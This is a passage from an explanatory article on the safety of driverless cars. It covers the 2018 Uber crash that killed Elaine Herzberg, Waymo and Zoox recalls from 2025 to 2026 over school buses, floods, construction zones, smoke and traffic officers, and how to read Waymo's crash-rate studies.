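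Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was some 110 metres away, which left ample room to stop. But the software first labelled her a vehicle, based on radar data, and then an "other" object, based on lidar data. The label kept changing between vehicle, other and bicycle, and was never pedestrian.

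Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it lost evidence of where she was heading. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It then usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking across the road, and two positions a second apart would have given a rough idea of her direction.

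The software labelled the pedestrian as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to brake safely, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). It then delayed braking for another second because Uber had built in a delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road.

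The unstable labels were a perception failure, but discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions and delaying braking were design choices. The NTSB also found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. These findings don't establish that the training data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night. More examples might have made the label more stable, but a system that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions could have predicted her path even with the wrong label. Uber later made extensive changes to the software.

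### Recalls from December 2025 to November 2026

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so they can respond by updating the software or changing where and when the cars drive. The table lists six recalls by Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company. The figure of 4,488 vehicles comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

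| Scene | Recall filed | Vehicles | Did the car detect the hazard? | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses (Waymo) | December 2025 | 3,067 | Yes | New software |
| Flooded roads (Waymo) | May 2026 | 3,791 | Yes | Restricted operation |
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo) | July 2026 | 3,871 | Not always | Restricted operation |
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | July 2026 | 105 | Apparently not | Restricted operation |
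| Closed freeway lanes (Waymo) | November 2026 | 4,488 | Not reported | Restricted operation |
| Officers directing traffic (Waymo) | November 2026 | 4,488 | Yes, then lost sight of the officer | New software |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, publishes the recall filings that manufacturers write, so the descriptions below are mostly the companies' own.

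### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some drove on too early. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes indicated that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off.

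A new prediction method interacted badly with an old rule, making errors more common in one type of scene although the scenes themselves had not changed. Nothing in this account suggests that the cars overlooked the buses. Waymo identified the cause in October 2025 while analysing an increase in such events, and finished installing a fix on 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

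Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus passing violations by Waymo cars. Five happened after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. A missing update can't explain the Austin incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating.

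In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The fix therefore did not end the problem, though the later violations could have a different cause from the one Waymo corrected. The number of violations also doesn't show whether the rate fell, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

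### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove into it. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping, which can lead to a loss of control.

This looks like a failure of decision-making. If the car had already detected the water, more labelled images of floods would probably not have helped, unless the difficulty was in judging the depth, which the word "potentially" leaves open. A car could detect water with high confidence but still be very uncertain whether it was 5 or 50 centimetres deep, and its software would then need a rule for how much uncertainty is enough to stop.

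On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall on 6 May. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

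### Construction zones and the California freeway ban

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 construction-zone incidents of two kinds. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed six times to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the May incidents to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The April cases were therefore perception failures, but outsiders can't tell whether perception failed in the May cases. One passenger says in CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights.

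Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. All the cars run much the same software, so if several meet the same closure on the same night, they are likely to fail in the same way. Like frames from one video, the 13 incidents may amount to only a few independent cases.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. The update addressed both faults: it improved recognition and gave construction zones more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, which should help even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and more remote assistance.

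Similar incidents continued in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's later filing, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

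The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips elsewhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo was still working on new software when it announced the closed-lane recall on 20 November.

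The July filing describes 13 incidents over 38 days, and the November one describes 11 over 40 days. These counts don't suggest a large improvement, but they don't show that the June update failed. The fleet grew between the two periods, Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first, and its first list leaves out some "other events". A useful comparison would need the number of incidents per construction zone passed.

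### Smoke and hand signals

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car came upon an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, with no cones blocking the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, so this was at least partly a perception failure.

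A system can learn to recognise smoke and treat it as a reason to stop, even though more training data can't help it see a fire engine that the smoke hides completely. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released software on 15 July that improved how the cars detect and respond to smoke.

Zoox found no other event of this kind, which makes the fix hard to check on the road. The affected software had been in use for about 12 weeks. If the true rate was one event in 12 weeks and the fix did nothing, another 12 weeks of the same driving would have a 37% chance of passing without an event. Ruling out that rate at 95% confidence would take about 36 weeks without an event, so simulated or staged smoke is a more practical test.

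*Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Zoox recall came a week after the top US car-safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and emergency crews. Waymo's other November recall fits that pattern. AutoSpies reports that on 8 May a Waymo car stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

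The car had responded correctly to the officer's signal, but acted as if the instruction had ended when the officer disappeared from view. The Tempe software also discarded something it had already detected. A test on single images would miss this kind of failure, because a detector could correctly report an officer with a raised hand in one frame and no visible officer in the next. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

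### Restricting where the cars drive

Four of the six recalls began with a restriction on where or when the cars could drive. Such a restriction changes the deployment mix but not the model. In the running example, excluding all fast scenes would reduce the system's deployment error from 13.2% to 2%. If the restriction excluded only 90% of fast scenes, 4 of every 64 remaining scenes would be fast, and the error would be 3.75%.

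The main advantage of a restriction is speed. Waymo restricted driving near likely floods on the day of the incident, while its construction-zone update began four weeks after the May restriction. The update for hand signals began four months after the crash. The company can also restrict driving without knowing whether perception or decision was at fault.

But someone has to identify the dangerous scenes before the car reaches them. Weather forecasts and lists of planned roadworks help with some floods and closures, but they are little use for a lane closed after a crash or for police slowing traffic. This may be why the California ban covers whole freeways, even though nearly all driving on them is ordinary. The ban will presumably move some trips to city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so it could add risk there.

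Restrictions also remove the experience a company needs to show that a fix works. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. These tests can show how the software responds to closures, but a careful specialist may take over before anyone learns what the car would have done.

### Waymo's crash rates

The failures above come from a fleet with a low crash rate. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares Waymo's crashes with estimates of human drivers' crashes over the same distance, regardless of fault, for 11 types of crash. The table takes the study's results from Waymo's summary. It also includes an earlier comparison described in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of insurance claims described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous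 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo's latest company figures.

| Comparison | Miles | Outcome | Reduction from human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| | | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% |
| | | Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% |
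| | | Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% |
| | | Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% |
| | | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |
| Waymo's own figures, to June 2026 | Over 270 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| | | Crashes with serious injury or worse | 95% |

The 95% interval for the reduction in intersection crashes runs from 87% to 99%. In its latest figures, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. If that is 82% of the benchmark total, the benchmark is about 1,026 crashes and Waymo had about 185. Allowing for random variation in the count of 185, the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. One version of Waymo's safety page reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, or 87 fewer, which implies six or seven actual crashes and an interval of about 85% to 98%. Both calculations treat the human benchmark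 as exact, although it is an estimate.

That benchmark is the weakest part of the comparison. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to correct for the missing ones and also match the kinds of road and vehicle. The insurance study avoids police reports. It also found reductions of 86% and 90% against recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles alone don't explain the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types among crashes that occurred. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction, but this method can't show whether the total crash rate is low.

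Waymo's own researchers wrote the 2025 paper, although peer review and federal crash reports provide some check. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads and that the most serious crashes are rare. The paper's 56.7 million miles of data end in January 2025, before Waymo opened freeway service to the public and before it released the software in the school-bus recall. The paper is therefore good evidence about ordinary city driving by earlier versions, but very weak evidence about freeway construction zones.

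### A low average and repeated failures

The crash studies and the recalls cover partly different events. Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash, so it can't raise the injury-crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour covered by its school-bus recall or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Even a large increase in such incidents might leave every figure in the table unchanged.

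If some incidents did cause injuries, they could still have little effect on the average, which weights each kind of scene by the distance driven in it. Suppose one mile in 100,000 is in a closed lane, and the injury-crash rate there is 100 times Waymo's average, or about 18 times the human average over all driving. In 270 million miles, the fleet would drive 2,700 miles in closed lanes and have an expected 0.19 injury crashes there, with an 83% chance of none. The closed lanes would raise the overall rate by only 0.1%, and the reduction from the human benchmark would still round to 82%.

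The total number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate per mile falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. A larger fleet will also encounter more closed lanes and stopped buses, so a rare failure that a small fleet never encountered can happen weekly without any change in the software.

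Human mistakes are spread across millions of drivers, few of whom meet the same unusual road closure on the same night. Driverless cars that run the same software share its faults, and a fault recurs until the company changes the software or keeps the cars away from scenes that trigger it. Because the cars share software, one successful update also improves the whole fleet.

For construction workers or children leaving a bus, a driverless car's error rate in that kind of scene matters more than its average over all miles. A fair comparison would use human drivers in the same scene. Before deciding on the December 2025 recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the filing gives neither that rate nor Waymo's own. Publishing both rates, per thousand stopped buses, would show whether the cars do worse than people.
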